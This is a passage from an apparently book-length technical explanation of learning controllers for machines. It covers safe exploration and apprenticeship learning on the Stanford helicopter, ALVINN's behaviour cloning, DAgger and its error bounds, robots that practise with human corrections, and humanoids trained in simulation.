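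From a known state, the algorithm uses its table to calculate two policies. The first earns the most reward without leaving the known states, and the algorithm follows it if that reward is close to the best possible. Otherwise, it follows the second, which is the policy most likely to reach an unknown state within a set number of steps. The algorithm finds this second policy by treating all unknown states as a single state with the maximum reward and giving every known state a reward of zero.

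Kearns and Singh prove that E3 gets close to the best possible reward after a number of actions that grows only polynomially, roughly as a fixed power of the number of states. But on a helicopter, the unknown states include most of the dangerous ones. Twelve numbers describe a helicopter's position, orientation, speed and rotation. Dividing the range of each into ten gives a trillion states, many of them nose-down, spinning or close to the ground. E3 steers the helicopter towards these states because it has no data there.

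Abbeel and Ng (2005) object in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning* that the exploration algorithm E3 would try states that lead to a crash, and could well cause an explosion in a chemical plant. Abbeel, Coates and colleagues add in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* that exploration policies "do not even try to fly the helicopter well".

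The objection is consistent with the proof. Kearns and Singh average the reward over a long run, so a learner can make up for its "youthful mistakes" if it can still act afterwards. Such problems are usually described as Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) points out that guarantees for exploration tend to assume that the process is ergodic, meaning that some policy can eventually get from any state to any other. Most physical systems are not ergodic, because they would break before a learner had explored much. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) calls states that a learner cannot leave "fatal states".

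*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) presents negative results for learners in environments where mistakes can be permanent. Its conclusion is more pessimistic: the difficulty will not disappear as AI advances. It proposes letting a mentor do the exploring, and Abbeel and Ng had also relied on a teacher.

### The pilot who broke the rotor

Exploration is still risky when a person does it. In a footnote, Abbeel and Ng describe their first crash, which happened while a pilot was flying manually to explore the helicopter's limits. The pilot moved the control sticks through their extreme ranges. This overstrained the rotor head (the assembly that holds the blades), which broke apart in mid-air.

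The pilot had good reason to move the sticks so far, because calmly correcting every tilt in the same way produces uninformative data, as it did with the pendulum's controller. Control engineers therefore ask for deliberate extra movements, which they call persistent excitation, but large movements also put more load on the machine. Offline training keeps an untrained controller from flying the helicopter, but someone still has to fly it to make the recordings, and those flights can destroy it too.

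The team reduced this risk in its later work on auto-rotation, an emergency landing in which air flowing through the blades keeps the rotor turning without the engine. Large stick movements during auto-rotation would slow the rotor and could make the helicopter impossible to control. Abbeel and colleagues therefore had the pilot make small, gentle movements with the engine disengaged and large ones under power. They included rotor speed as an input to the equations for the helicopter's motion, so the same equations applied in both conditions. Powered flights could then supply most of the data, and only the equation for rotor speed needed recordings of auto-rotation.

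### Learning the machine instead of the commands

Abbeel and Ng propose the following procedure, which they call apprenticeship learning:

1. Let a teacher perform the task several times. Record the states and commands, and calculate the teacher's average score.
2. Fit a model of the machine's dynamics to all the recordings so far.
3. Compute the best policy for that model.
4. Fly that policy several times and record the flights.
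5. If it scores about as well as the teacher, stop. Otherwise add the new recordings to the old ones and go back to step 2.

Step 2 uses supervised learning to fit a forward model like Jordan's, which predicts the helicopter's motion from its state and the pilot's command. Kretchmar's obstacle was that nobody knows the right command. This model doesn't need it, because it learns from the motion that followed the pilot's command, and every recording contains that motion. Bad flying is therefore still usable data, whereas behaviour cloning would copy it. Abbeel and Ng point out that bad demonstrations can be enough, as long as they pass through the states that a good policy would visit.

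The helicopter's model was a set of equations for its accelerations. The equation for rolling sideways was essentially

change in roll speed = B × roll speed + C × stick position + D

and linear regression, the simplest form of supervised learning, can find B, C and D from the recordings. For one helicopter, B was about −5.7 per second. If the stick stays still, any departure from the steady roll speed therefore shrinks to about a third in 0.2 seconds.

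Step 3 computes a policy from the model, without training anything on the pilot's commands, much as an engineer who knew the effects of gravity and the motor could calculate good values of k and d for the balanced stick. The team gave the computer a desired path and a reward that fell with the square of the distance from it. An optimisation method then replaced the model with simpler linear equations around the path and found the best feedback rule for them. It repeated this around the path that the rule would produce. This gave a list of feedback gains for each moment of the manoeuvre. Stanford's announcement, *Stanford's 'autonomous' helicopters teach themselves to fly* (2008), attributes the skill to watching a human pilot's manoeuvres. Those manoeuvres supplied data for the model and, in the later work, the path, and the computer worked out the commands.

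The procedure never flies a policy designed to explore. Abbeel and Ng say that policies designed to perform well tend to be more benign, and that none of the many dozens they had flown ever deliberately jerked the helicopter back and forth as the pilot had.

Some of the computed policies were still unfit to fly. According to Abbeel and colleagues, the first controllers for aerobatics were unstable on the real helicopter and switched rapidly between low and high commands. The team fixed this by penalizing changes in the command. They also tried an algorithm that adjusts the weights in the reward until the resulting policy resembles the pilot's flying. The algorithm often produced weights that led to unsafe policies, so the team chose the weights by hand.

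### How accurate the model has to be

A policy that flies well in the model may fly badly in the air. The Simulation Lemma limits the difference. Kearns and Singh proved a version of it for E3, and Abbeel and Ng use this one:

|U_M − U_M′| ≤ H² × ε × R_max + p × H × R_max

U_M is the average total reward a policy collects in one trial on the real machine M, and U_M′ is the same average in the model M′. H is the number of steps in a trial, and R_max is the largest reward available in one step. Rewards cannot be negative.

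The other two symbols describe the model's errors. Suppose the model is accurate for some set of states and actions. Within that set, ε is the largest error in its prediction of the next state. Abbeel and Ng measure this error by adding the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities of each possible next state and halving the total, so 0 means a perfect prediction and 1 means a completely wrong one. The symbol p is the probability that the policy leaves the set during a trial on the real machine.

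The formula is a worst-case estimate. At each step, the model's behaviour differs from the machine's with probability at most ε, so the probability that they differ at least once in H steps is at most H × ε. If they do, the lemma assumes that the reward for the whole trial, H × R_max, is lost. It assumes the same loss if the policy leaves the well-modelled set, which happens with probability p.

In a five-second manoeuvre with ten commands a second, H is 50. If the largest reward per step is 1, ε is 0.001 and p is 0.02, the two terms are 2.5 and 1, so the model's predicted score is within 3.5 of the true one, out of a possible 50. For an 80-second flight with the same ε and p, H is 800 and the limit on the error becomes 640 + 16 = 656 out of 800, which is too loose to be very informative. Counting only the reward that remains after the model and machine diverge reduces the 640 to about 250.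 *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) likewise finds the original bound quite loose and derives the tightest possible version.

Real flights can go better than either figure suggests, because feedback corrects small errors before they grow. The lemma gives no credit for this.

The lemma requires the model to be accurate only in the states that the policy is likely to visit. Abbeel and Ng can start with a model that is good only near the teacher's flights, whereas E3 may have to learn about the whole system.

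### Why the loop ends, and what can go wrong first

Suppose the teacher has flown often enough for every model to predict the teacher's score accurately. The algorithm searches for the policy that scores best in the model, and the teacher's policy is one of the candidates, so the chosen policy must score at least as well as the teacher's in the model. If it does clearly worse than the teacher's in the air, the model's prediction for it was too high. By the Simulation Lemma, the policy must then have had a reasonable chance of reaching states where the model was inaccurate. Recordings from those states improve the next model. Since each state needs only a limited number of visits before the model is accurate there, only a limited number of policies can fail.

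That limited number can still be enormous. For a toy system with ten states, two actions and 50 steps per trial, the formula in the proof requires about 460 trillion demonstrations by the teacher to guarantee, with 95% probability, that the final policy scores at most 5 less than the teacher. The helicopter team never needed more than three rounds of the procedure, so the theorem explains why the loop can work but does not predict how long it takes.

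The theorem also limits only the number of poor trials, and any of them could be a crash. In the theorem, a crash is only a low score, and the next trial starts as usual. Even the final policy may be dangerous. If the teacher scores 50 every time, a policy that matches the teacher in nine trials and scores 0 in the tenth by crashing at the first step averages 45, which is within the tolerance of 5.

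Searching for the best policy also tends to favour policies that exploit the model's mistakes. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a model can predict much better results than the machine would really get in states for which it has little data, so the search favours policies that lead there. A policy chosen to fly well can therefore reach unfamiliar states by accident, whereas E3 would go there on purpose. *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control*, a blog post on the 2005 paper, raises a related concern it calls "double approximation", which is that the computer finds only an approximately optimal policy for an approximate model.

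The proof depends on the stronger assumption that some setting of the model's parameters describes the machine correctly, apart from random noise. Abbeel and colleagues admit that this is "highly unlikely to hold true" for their helicopter. Their model leaves out the air that the rotor sets in motion, and its predictions of vertical acceleration during some aggressive manoeuvres were wrong by up to three times the acceleration of gravity.

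If the model cannot represent the helicopter's dynamics exactly, new data can make it less accurate for the flights that matter. Only the first round includes the teacher's flights, so they make up a shrinking share of the data, and the regression may fit them less accurately to fit the later flights better. Ross and Bagnell tested this on a simulated helicopter that had to hover in strong random disturbances, in some runs with a delay that the model could not represent. Abbeel's method improved on the first policy and then stopped improving. Ross and Bagnell's method collected half of each round's data from the current policy and half from a fixed source, such as the expert. Its policy kept improving and eventually did better than the expert controller.

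They also prove that their method either finds a good policy or shows that no model of the chosen type fits the data well. The method therefore does not need a correct model, but its trials are still dangerous. During training, they stopped the simulation whenever the helicopter strayed too far from hovering, because at that point a person would have had to recover a real helicopter.

### What the helicopters flew

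Abbeel and colleagues reported the first aerobatic results, which were flips, rolls and two kinds of funnel (a fast sideways circle with the nose or tail pointing at the centre). For the flips and rolls, the pilot recorded only five minutes of flight, moving each control back and forth at a range of speeds. The sensors worked poorly upside down, so all the data came from upright flight. The model still worked for flips because the team had written its equations relative to the helicopter's body. Once gravity is accounted for separately, the forces on the helicopter don't depend on which way up it is. Lippi's network, by contrast, had to learn a force that grew with the angle, and it failed at angles missing from its training data.

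The first flip controller oscillated, so the team increased the penalty for changing the commands. They did not need more data for the model. For the funnels, they had to go through the procedure twice. In the tail-in version, the helicopter flew twelve circuits of 5 m radius with a typical position error of 1.5 m and a heading error of 15 degrees. The team says that expert pilots can maintain this accuracy for one or two circuits at most.

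By 2010, Abbeel and colleagues were using 20 minutes of general flight data for all manoeuvres, plus about ten demonstrations of each new one. No demonstration was perfect, so an algorithm aligned about five of the better ones in time and estimated the path the pilot had intended. It then used the same demonstrations to correct the model built from the general data at each point along that path. The helicopters could learn a new manoeuvre in less than an hour. They flew complete airshows, performing loops, rolls, flips and other stunts without a pause, and the pilot agreed that the controller flew better than he had in his demonstrations.

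The last step of the procedure, adding the helicopter's own flights to the data, made its flying more accurate. On its first attempt at one airshow, the helicopter was typically 3.29 m from the intended path. With the new data in the model, the distance fell to 1.75 m.

The demonstrated path also mattered. In the tic-toc, the helicopter swings like an upside-down pendulum with its tail towards the ground. The team had repeatedly failed to fly this manoeuvre using paths written by hand, but it worked the first time with a path estimated from demonstrations.

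The helicopter could also fly a stunt that nobody had demonstrated to it. In "chaos", often considered the hardest manoeuvre, it flips in place while spinning about its own vertical axis, here at 320 degrees per second. The pilot demonstrated only the flips, so a controller that just copied the pilot's commands would have had no example of the spin. The team computed commands for tilting the rotor separately from the spin and corrected them for how far the body turned between one command and the next.

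The clearest evidence about damage comes from the auto-rotation landings. The helicopter made 25 of them and touched down gently every time, with no damage. These landings tested a finished controller, so they do not show how risky the earlier trials were. In all the computer-controlled flights, a safety pilot held down a switch on his transmitter to let the computer's commands through, and he could take control with his own sticks by releasing it. Abbeel and colleagues do not report how often he had to take over or how many crashes there were, although the phrase "our first crash" in the 2005 footnote suggests more than one.

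## Copying an expert offline: from road vehicles to robot arms

The Stanford team used its pilot's flights to learn how the helicopter moved. Behaviour cloning is simpler, because the network copies the expert's recorded commands. The network takes control only after training, so its first command should already be sensible.

A controller that copies an expert may go wrong by its hundredth command, because its own earlier commands have helped to determine where the machine is. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran into this problem in the late 1980s with a van that learned to follow roads.

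### A van that learned to steer

The van was the Navlab, a modified Chevrolet carrying a camera, a laser range finder and several computers. Pomerleau (1989), in *ALVINN*, describes the network that steered it, whose name stands for Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network. Its inputs were a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, a laser image of 8 by 32, and one value indicating whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. These 1,217 values fed 29 hidden units, which fed 45 outputs that each stood for a steering direction, from sharp left to sharp right. The van steered in the direction with the highest output. (A 46th output supplied the brightness value for the next image.)

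Pomerleau first trained the network on 1,200 artificial road scenes drawn by a program, because he expected it to be difficult to film enough real roads in enough different conditions. The program, rather than a driver, supplied the correct steering for each scene by using the road's position to calculate the curve that would bring the van to the middle of the road 7 m ahead. After 40 passes through these scenes, the network came within two steering units of the correct direction in about 90% of new artificial scenes. It then drove the Navlab along a 400 m path through a wooded part of the campus, in sunny autumn weather, at half a metre per second.

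The artificial scenes took six hours to compute, and a network trained on gentle curves could fail at a sharp real one. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes training a network on a human driver's steering instead. The new network used only the camera image, with five hidden units and 30 outputs, so it had fewer than 5,000 weights. A person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour while an on-board computer trained the network on each camera image and the driver's steering at that moment. Although the network learned during the drive, this was still offline training because only the driver's commands reached the steering.

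After about five minutes, the network could take over. It drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. Separate networks learned to drive on a dirt road, a cycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway. Each drove for up to half a mile, until the road ended or reached a difficult junction. ALVINN later drove on highways in light traffic at 55 miles per hour, according to the entry for Pomerleau's 1992 thesis in VisionBib's annotated bibliography, under *15.3.25 CMU Road Followers, ALVINN YARF MANIAC*.

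### Recoveries that the driver never demonstrated

A good driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the recordings contain no views from the edge and no examples of steering back. Pomerleau had pointed this out in the 1989 paper, before the network had learned from a driver. The driver could swerve on purpose to supply these examples, but the network would also learn to swerve unless someone paused the training during each swerve.

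To solve this, Pomerleau shifted each image sideways in software, seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 25 cm. Nearby parts of the road moved further across the image than distant parts, as they would if the van had moved. This produced 14 extra images from positions the van had never occupied, up to 1.75 m to either side. The program then adjusted the driver's steering direction to suit each position. On a straight road, for example, a van 1 m off centre that has to reach the middle 7 m ahead must follow an arc with a radius of 25 m. If it is 25 cm off centre, the radius is about 98 m.

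Long straight stretches were also a problem, because a network that received hundreds of similar images in a row would forget how to take a curve. The computer therefore kept a collection of 200 scenes. For each new camera image, it replaced 15 scenes: the ten that the network already handled best and five chosen at random. The random choice gradually removed scenes in which the driver had briefly steered the wrong way.

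Shifting the images works because a simple geometric rule gives the correct steering for every position on the road. Few other machines have such a rule. If a robot arm has picked up a shirt by the wrong corner, no one can work out the correct command by shifting the image, so the examples of recovery have to come from another source.

### How a small error leads to a crash

Suppose a task takes T steps, and the cost of each step is between 0 (good) and 1 (bad). Let e be the probability that the copy chooses a different command from the expert in the situations that the expert visits. This is the error that offline training measures. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classical bound for behaviour cloning:

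cost of the copy ≤ cost of the expert + e × T²

The probability that the copy has made at least one mistake by step t is at most e × t. After a mistake, it may be in a situation that the recordings do not cover, where the measured error does not apply. The bound therefore assumes the full penalty of 1 at every remaining step. Adding this up over all T steps gives a total that grows with the square of T.

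If a copy agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time, e is 0.001. Over 20 seconds at 50 commands a second, T is 1,000, and e × T² is also 1,000. The total cost can never exceed T, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for this copy.

The bound is a worst case, but a machine beside a cliff comes close to it. Suppose the first mistake sends the machine over the edge, and that step and every later one count as failed. The machine gets through 1,000 steps without a mistake 37% of the time (0.999 to the power of 1,000), and it averages 368 failed steps. A 100-step task averages only 4.9, so a task that is ten times as long has 75 times as many failed steps. If the machine could recover immediately after each mistake, 1,000 steps would include only e × T = 1 failed step on average.

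### DAgger

Ross and colleagues wanted to guarantee a cost that grows with T instead of T². Their method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects training examples from the situations that the copy itself gets into:

1. Let the expert perform the task, record the situations and commands, and train a first policy on them.
2. Let the current policy run the machine, and record the situations it reaches.
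3. Ask the expert for the correct command in each of those situations.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones, and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Go back to step 2. After enough rounds, keep the policy that performs best in a final test.

The expert can keep part of the control in step 2. At each moment, the computer uses the expert's command with some probability and the learner's otherwise, and it lowers that probability each round.

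DAgger's bound is, apart from a constant,

cost of the copy ≤ cost of the expert + c × e × T

Here e is the error in the situations that the learned policies visited. The factor c is the most that a single wrong command can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always correct the mistake at once, c is about 1, and the extra cost in the example is 1 instead of 1,000. But DAgger works by teaching a policy how to recover, so it can't help with a wrong command that wrecks the machine, which no expert could recover from. If such a command is possible, c can be as large as T, and the bound is e × T² again.

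The researchers tested DAgger in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a floating track that the kart can fall off. A person demonstrated the steering, and a policy trained only on those laps did not improve when given more of them, because nearly all were alike. With DAgger, the policy rarely fell off after 5 rounds of one lap each, and never after 15.

In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The plain copy often got stuck against obstacles, where it had no example of how to jump. DAgger's policy also got stuck in the early rounds, but the planner then supplied the right command for that position.

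In both games, DAgger got the data it needed from early failures, which did no damage because the game put the kart back on the track after every fall. On a real road, step 2 would mean letting a half-trained policy drive towards the edge to find out what it does there. DAgger therefore brings back some of the danger that offline training had removed. The policies start from the expert's examples, so their first drives should be far better than random ones, but the proof requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to c × T. That is about a thousand rounds in the example, although DAgger needed no more than 20 in the games.

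Sharing control with the expert only partly reduces the danger, because the computer chooses at random whose command to use and may choose the learner's at a dangerous moment. On real robots, a person usually watches and takes over when something is going wrong, and the computer adds the person's corrections to the data. Researchers call this human-gated DAgger. It protects the machine if the person notices the problem and reacts in time.

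### Newer bounds, and why continuous commands are harder

For more than a decade, the difference between T² and T was the standard argument for methods like DAgger. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the difference is smaller than it seemed. The older bound treats the error per step, e, as fixed. But a recording of a longer task also contains more examples, so if the same policy is used at every step, the error per step falls as tasks get longer, which cancels one of the two factors of T.

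Their result applies most simply to an expert who always gives the same command in the same situation. If the learner chooses among a finite number of policies, one of which is the expert's, the expected loss is at most about

R × ln(number of policies / δ) / n

where n is the number of recordings, R is the largest total reward available in one attempt, and δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. With a million policies, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 recordings, the loss is about 1.7% of R, leaving out a constant factor. The percentage is the same for a task of 100 steps and one of 10,000. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the policies, learning online from the expert cannot improve on this in the worst case.

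This favours offline training, but it assumes that the copy can match the expert exactly. That is reasonable when the commands are a few buttons, as in Mario. But a motor command is a continuous number, which a network will almost never reproduce exactly. Whether offline training still works then depends on whether these small errors grow.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a copy's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. In some tasks this happens to every copy that is smooth and deterministic, meaning that its commands change gradually with the situation and involve no chance. It happens even if the expert is also smooth and the machine damps out disturbances on its own. The result covers any method that learns only from the expert's recordings, including offline reinforcement learning.

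The balanced stick can show how a copy may fit the recordings perfectly and still fail. Suppose the expert is a controller with k = 17.8 and d = 6. After the first moments of each recording, the stick returns to upright in a regular way, with its speed always equal to −2 times its angle. The expert's command is then

−17.8 × angle − 6 × (−2 × angle) = −5.8 × angle

A copy that uses only the angle, with k = 5.8 and d = 0, therefore gives exactly the right command at every recorded point, and it brings the stick upright as long as the stick follows the recorded pattern. But 5.8 is less than the 9.8 needed to overcome gravity, so any deviation from the pattern doubles about every 0.35 seconds. An error of a hundredth of a degree, which the expert would easily have corrected, topples the stick in under five seconds.

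Recordings in which someone had nudged the stick would have ruled out this copy, because they would have shown how the expert responds at other combinations of angle and speed. The theorem does not cover recordings that are spread out enough in this way, or policies that are not smooth, use a memory of earlier measurements, or choose their commands partly at random. Many recent robot policies have some of these features, because they choose a short sequence of commands at once, which researchers call action chunking, and draw it from a learned range of possibilities. Simchowitz and colleagues report experiments in which such policies did better.

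### When the expert is a numerical optimiser

A human expert can answer only a limited number of questions, and can demonstrate a recovery from a dangerous situation only after the machine has entered it. If the machine's equations are known, a numerical optimiser avoids both limits, because it can calculate the best commands from any starting point, including one in which the real machine would be about to crash.

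*Offline Supervised Learning V.S. Online Direct Policy Optimization* compares two ways of using those equations to train a network. In the supervised version, the network learns from the optimiser's solutions. In the direct version, a computer simulates the plant with the network in control, calculates the total cost, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The direct version is online only in simulation, so neither version puts a machine at risk. However, the comparison shows how much a random start slows learning.

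The measure is the network's objective value, where lower is better, divided by the optimiser's from the same starting point, so a perfect copy scores 1. On a satellite that had to stop turning and face a given direction, supervised learning averaged 1.003 after about two minutes of computing, including data generation. Direct optimisation averaged 1.048 after 87 minutes.

The second task was to land a quadrotor, and the researchers varied its length. These are the average cost ratios:

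| Time horizon | Direct, from random weights | Supervised | Supervised, then direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 1.63 | 1.15 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 157.71 | 9.59 | 2.31 |

A random network sends the simulated quadrotor further off course the longer it flies. At the longest horizon, the initial value of the cost function is so large that the algorithm can hardly find a direction in which to improve the weights. Supervised learning avoids this difficulty because it compares the network's commands with the expert's one at a time, without flying the quadrotor. Its weakness is that small errors accumulate once the trained network takes control.

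In a harder version of the landing task, with a wider range of starting points, offline error was a poor guide to performance in simulated flight. The researchers trained the same kind of network on two data sets. One contained solutions from randomly chosen starting points. The other, adaptive set also included solutions from states that a partly trained network had reached, much as in DAgger. Both networks had errors of around 0.0001 on held-out data. In simulated flight, however, the first network's cost ratio averaged 6.45 and reached 95 at worst, while the second's averaged 2.05 and reached 12.

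The paper proposes pre-training with supervised learning and then fine-tuning with direct optimisation. Fine-tuning the better of the two networks for another hour and a half lowered its average ratio to 1.06 and its worst to 1.28. The researchers tried giving the network with the random starting points more supervised training instead, but this made little difference to the cost of its flights. By then, the network already matched the optimiser's commands closely, but it still had to learn which of its small errors mattered.

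These results come from simulations with exact equations. Nobody has exact equations for folding a shirt, so a robot has to practise on real shirts to improve after pre-training.

### Robots that learn from demonstrations and then practise

Many leading robot policies are now vision-language-action models, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and produce motor commands. Engineers first train them on recordings of people operating robots by remote control. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model from the company Physical Intelligence. The model learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robots and has several billion weights, compared with ALVINN's 5,000.

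After this pre-training and some further demonstrations of a particular task, the robot attempts the task by itself. A person records whether each attempt succeeded, and in some attempts an expert watches and takes over to correct mistakes. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. The method uses these predictions to label each of the robot's actions positive if it turned out sufficiently better than expected and negative otherwise. It always labels the expert's corrections positive.

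The policy then trains on all the data by supervised learning, with the label as an extra input. When the robot next works, that input is set to "positive", which prompts the network to produce the kind of action that went well before. The method uses recordings to get the benefit of reinforcement learning. The policy changes only between rounds of practice, so the engineers can test each version before it practises.

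The researchers collected 300 attempts at folding T-shirts and shorts in each of two rounds, using four robots and no corrections. If every attempt ran to the 200-second time limit, 300 attempts would take about 17 robot-hours. The success rate was above 90% after the first round, and by the end of the second the robots folded 50% more items per hour than before they practised. For assembling cardboard boxes, each round used 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with corrections. The robots assembled fewer boxes per hour after the first round than before it, but twice the original number after the second. Practice roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest tasks, which were making espresso and folding varied laundry.

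Two systems from September 2026 need much less practice because they leave the large model unchanged and learn only a small correction to its commands, as in residual learning. PARTS, which Su, Yang and colleagues (2026) present in *From Pretraining to Proficiency*, practises only the steps at which the model often fails. When sorting Lego bricks, the model often failed to grip them, because it had learned from larger bricks and did not close the gripper far enough. The correction could change only the gripper's opening, by at most half of its range, while all the other joints followed the original model. After 17 minutes of practice, the robot sorted 82% of the bricks in time, up from 54%.

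In one task, an arm had to unplug a cable and insert it into another router. After 29 minutes of practice with PARTS, it succeeded 19 times in 20, up from 10 in 20. Placing earbuds in their case was harder, and success rose from about 10% to 40%. Nobody corrected the robot's movements during practice, but people chose the steps to work on, set the limits of the corrections, checked the earbud results and put objects back when the robot could not.

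Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, also tried to avoid most of the resetting. In their system, FIND, a vision-language model picks a task that is possible given the current state of the table, then classifies the robot's attempt as a success or failure. It more often picks tasks at which the robot has recently done badly. Across eight tasks, each with 50 demonstrations, average success rose from 55% to 71.9% over five training runs.

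In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts and a person had to step in 30 times, or once every 12 minutes on average. In 21 cases the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position, in seven objects were hard to separate, and in two an object was out of reach. The number was low in large part because the tasks came in pairs that undo each other, such as opening and closing a drawer, so the robot, unlike the helicopter, could nearly always get back to an earlier state.

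### What pre-training does to the danger of the first trials

In PARTS and FIND, the correction starts at zero, so the first trial runs the pre-trained model unchanged, apart from any random exploration. The model may fail half the time, but the failures are missed sockets or dropped mugs during movements that resemble a person's.

Pre-training also makes exploration gentler, because a learner that already succeeds fairly often can improve by trying small variations on what it does and has little reason to visit unfamiliar states. Amin and colleagues rely mostly on the natural variation in the policy's commands and on human corrections to find new behaviour. They call this reasonable when the initial policy already takes reasonable actions, though they see room for better methods. However, a robot that stays close to its demonstrations may never discover a very different and better way to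 do the task.

A robot that starts with a good pre-trained model can still get worse as it learns. Su and colleagues also tested EXPO-FT, which continues to change the large model itself, with the same pre-trained model and the same amount of practice. Success at the cable task fell from 50% to 20%, and the robot sometimes failed to unplug the cable, which it had previously done reliably. The comparison is a little unfair to EXPO-FT, because its published version uses human interventions, which this test did not allow. It still shows that a few dozen minutes of learning from sparse rewards can undo part of what the demonstrations taught. FIND guards against this by comparing the predicted results of the original and corrected commands and using the correction only if its predicted result is clearly better. Without this check, the robot improved much less.

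The other safeguard is a human supervisor, who is a less reliable expert than DAgger assumes. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots learning three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot stopped making progress, and their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of the corrections. Singh and Caniot (2026), in *When, Where, and What to Correct*, therefore use corrections to decide when the robot should adjust its movements and in which directions it should explore, rather than training it to copy them. The reward determines the adjustment. Average success on three precise tasks rose from 33% to 75%. Software can also do some of the supervising. *UniIntervene* (2026) reports 57% fewer human interventions than HIL-SERL, an established human-supervised method, and a higher success rate on all five of its tasks.

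The papers on π\*0.6, PARTS and FIND report successes and interventions but do not count broken parts, so the amount of damage that pre-training prevents is harder to estimate. All 30 interventions in FIND's six-hour run were to move objects, which suggests that the arm was not seriously damaged. Amin and colleagues thank their technicians for "robot maintenance and repair", so some things did wear out or break. Mistakes during learning also do less damage to an arm at a table than to a helicopter.

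## Training in simulation: humanoid robots and a fusion reactor

Behaviour cloning needs an expert whose commands the learner can copy. A person can show a humanoid robot what walking looks like, but cannot say how hard each of its 29 joints should push at every moment. If engineers can write down the machine's physics, they can instead let a reinforcement learner practise on a simulated machine. The learner may start from random behaviour, because the machine it breaks exists only in a computer. The usual procedure is as follows:

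1. Build a simulator from equations for the machine's motion and models of its sensors and motors.
2. Run thousands of copies at once, all under the control of one policy with random initial weights.
3. Give each copy slightly different physics, such as a heavier body, a more slippery floor or slower motors.
4. When the policy scores well, freeze its weights and switch off the random exploration.
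5. Run the frozen policy on the physical machine. If it fails, correct the simulator and go back to step 2.

Engineers call the transfer "zero-shot" if the policy works on the machine without any further training there.

Step 2 makes trial and error quick. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training on 4,096 simulated robots in parallel. If each robot fell every two seconds and the simulation ran no faster than real time, they would fall 30,000 times in about 15 seconds, about as many times as the pole fell in Jordan and Jacobs's longest runs. In five hours, they would collect more than two years of experience.

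### Varying the simulated machine

Step 3, domain randomisation, is needed because nobody knows the real machine's properties exactly. In the balanced-stick example, k must exceed gravity's effect, which is 9.8 divided by the stick's length in metres. A controller with k = 12 and some damping can therefore balance a 1 m stick, but it drops any stick shorter than 82 cm. If the simulated sticks range from 0.5 to 1.5 m, this controller fails on some of them and scores badly. Only controllers with k above 19.6 can balance them all, and these will also balance a real stick in that range whose length the engineer has measured wrongly.

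The learner usually doesn't receive the varied properties as inputs, so it has to find one policy that works across all their values. Such a policy may perform worse on the real machine than one designed for that machine alone. A wide range of physics also makes learning harder, so engineers try to choose ranges that include the real machine but aren't much wider than necessary. *Booster Gym* (2025) describes measuring how a real humanoid's joint responded to a sudden command to move by 0.1 radians. The simulated delay between sensor and motor then varied from 0 to 20 milliseconds.

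Training can also begin with easy physics. In *Multi-Gait Learning*, the minimum delay rose from two time steps to five as training went on. *HuMBLE* (2026) describes a humanoid that walked well in simulation but often stumbled in reality, because its ankles stayed stiff when a foot landed at an unexpected angle. The solution was to let the policy learn the style of walking on a flat floor first, then add rough ground to the simulation only in the second half of that training stage.

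### Humanoids that learned to walk in simulation

In *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the American robot company Figure described how its humanoid, Figure 02, learned to walk. Thousands of simulated robots with different physical properties practised on varied terrain while being subjected to trips, slips and shoves. Together they collected years of experience in a few hours. The simulation rewarded them for moving like humans in recordings, keeping to the requested speed, saving power and staying upright.

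The company then ran the network on ten physical robots without adjusting it for any of them. As in Kawato's experiments, a conventional feedback controller worked beside the network. It corrected each robot's joint torques about a thousand times a second to make up for errors in the simulated motors. Figure does not report how many times the robots fell, and acknowledges that a policy trained this way is "guaranteed to work only on these simulated robots".

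*Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) gives a much more detailed account. The Amazon team, which included Pieter Abbeel of the Stanford helicopter project, trained walking policies for two commercial humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, on a single graphics card. Training was quick partly because the simulator was fast and partly because the algorithms reused old experience instead of discarding it after each update. The simulation varied mass, friction, command delay and feedback gains, and pushed the robots every 5 to 10 seconds, or every 1 to 3 seconds in a harder version.

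Each simulated attempt ended when anything but a foot touched the ground. The reward included penalties for jerky commands and extreme postures. These penalties were small at first and grew as the robots stayed upright longer. The small early penalties made exploration easier because the robots could thrash about until they found a way to stand. On a physical robot, an engineer would instead want the strictest limits at the start, when the commands are worst.

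Seo and colleagues also used action bounds, but to stabilise learning rather than to protect a machine. The policy sent each joint a desired angle, and the bounds were the distances from the joint's usual position to its mechanical limits. The familiar drawback is that narrow bounds can leave a robot too weak for its task, because the desired angle determines the torque. The team recommends removing the bounds if that happens.

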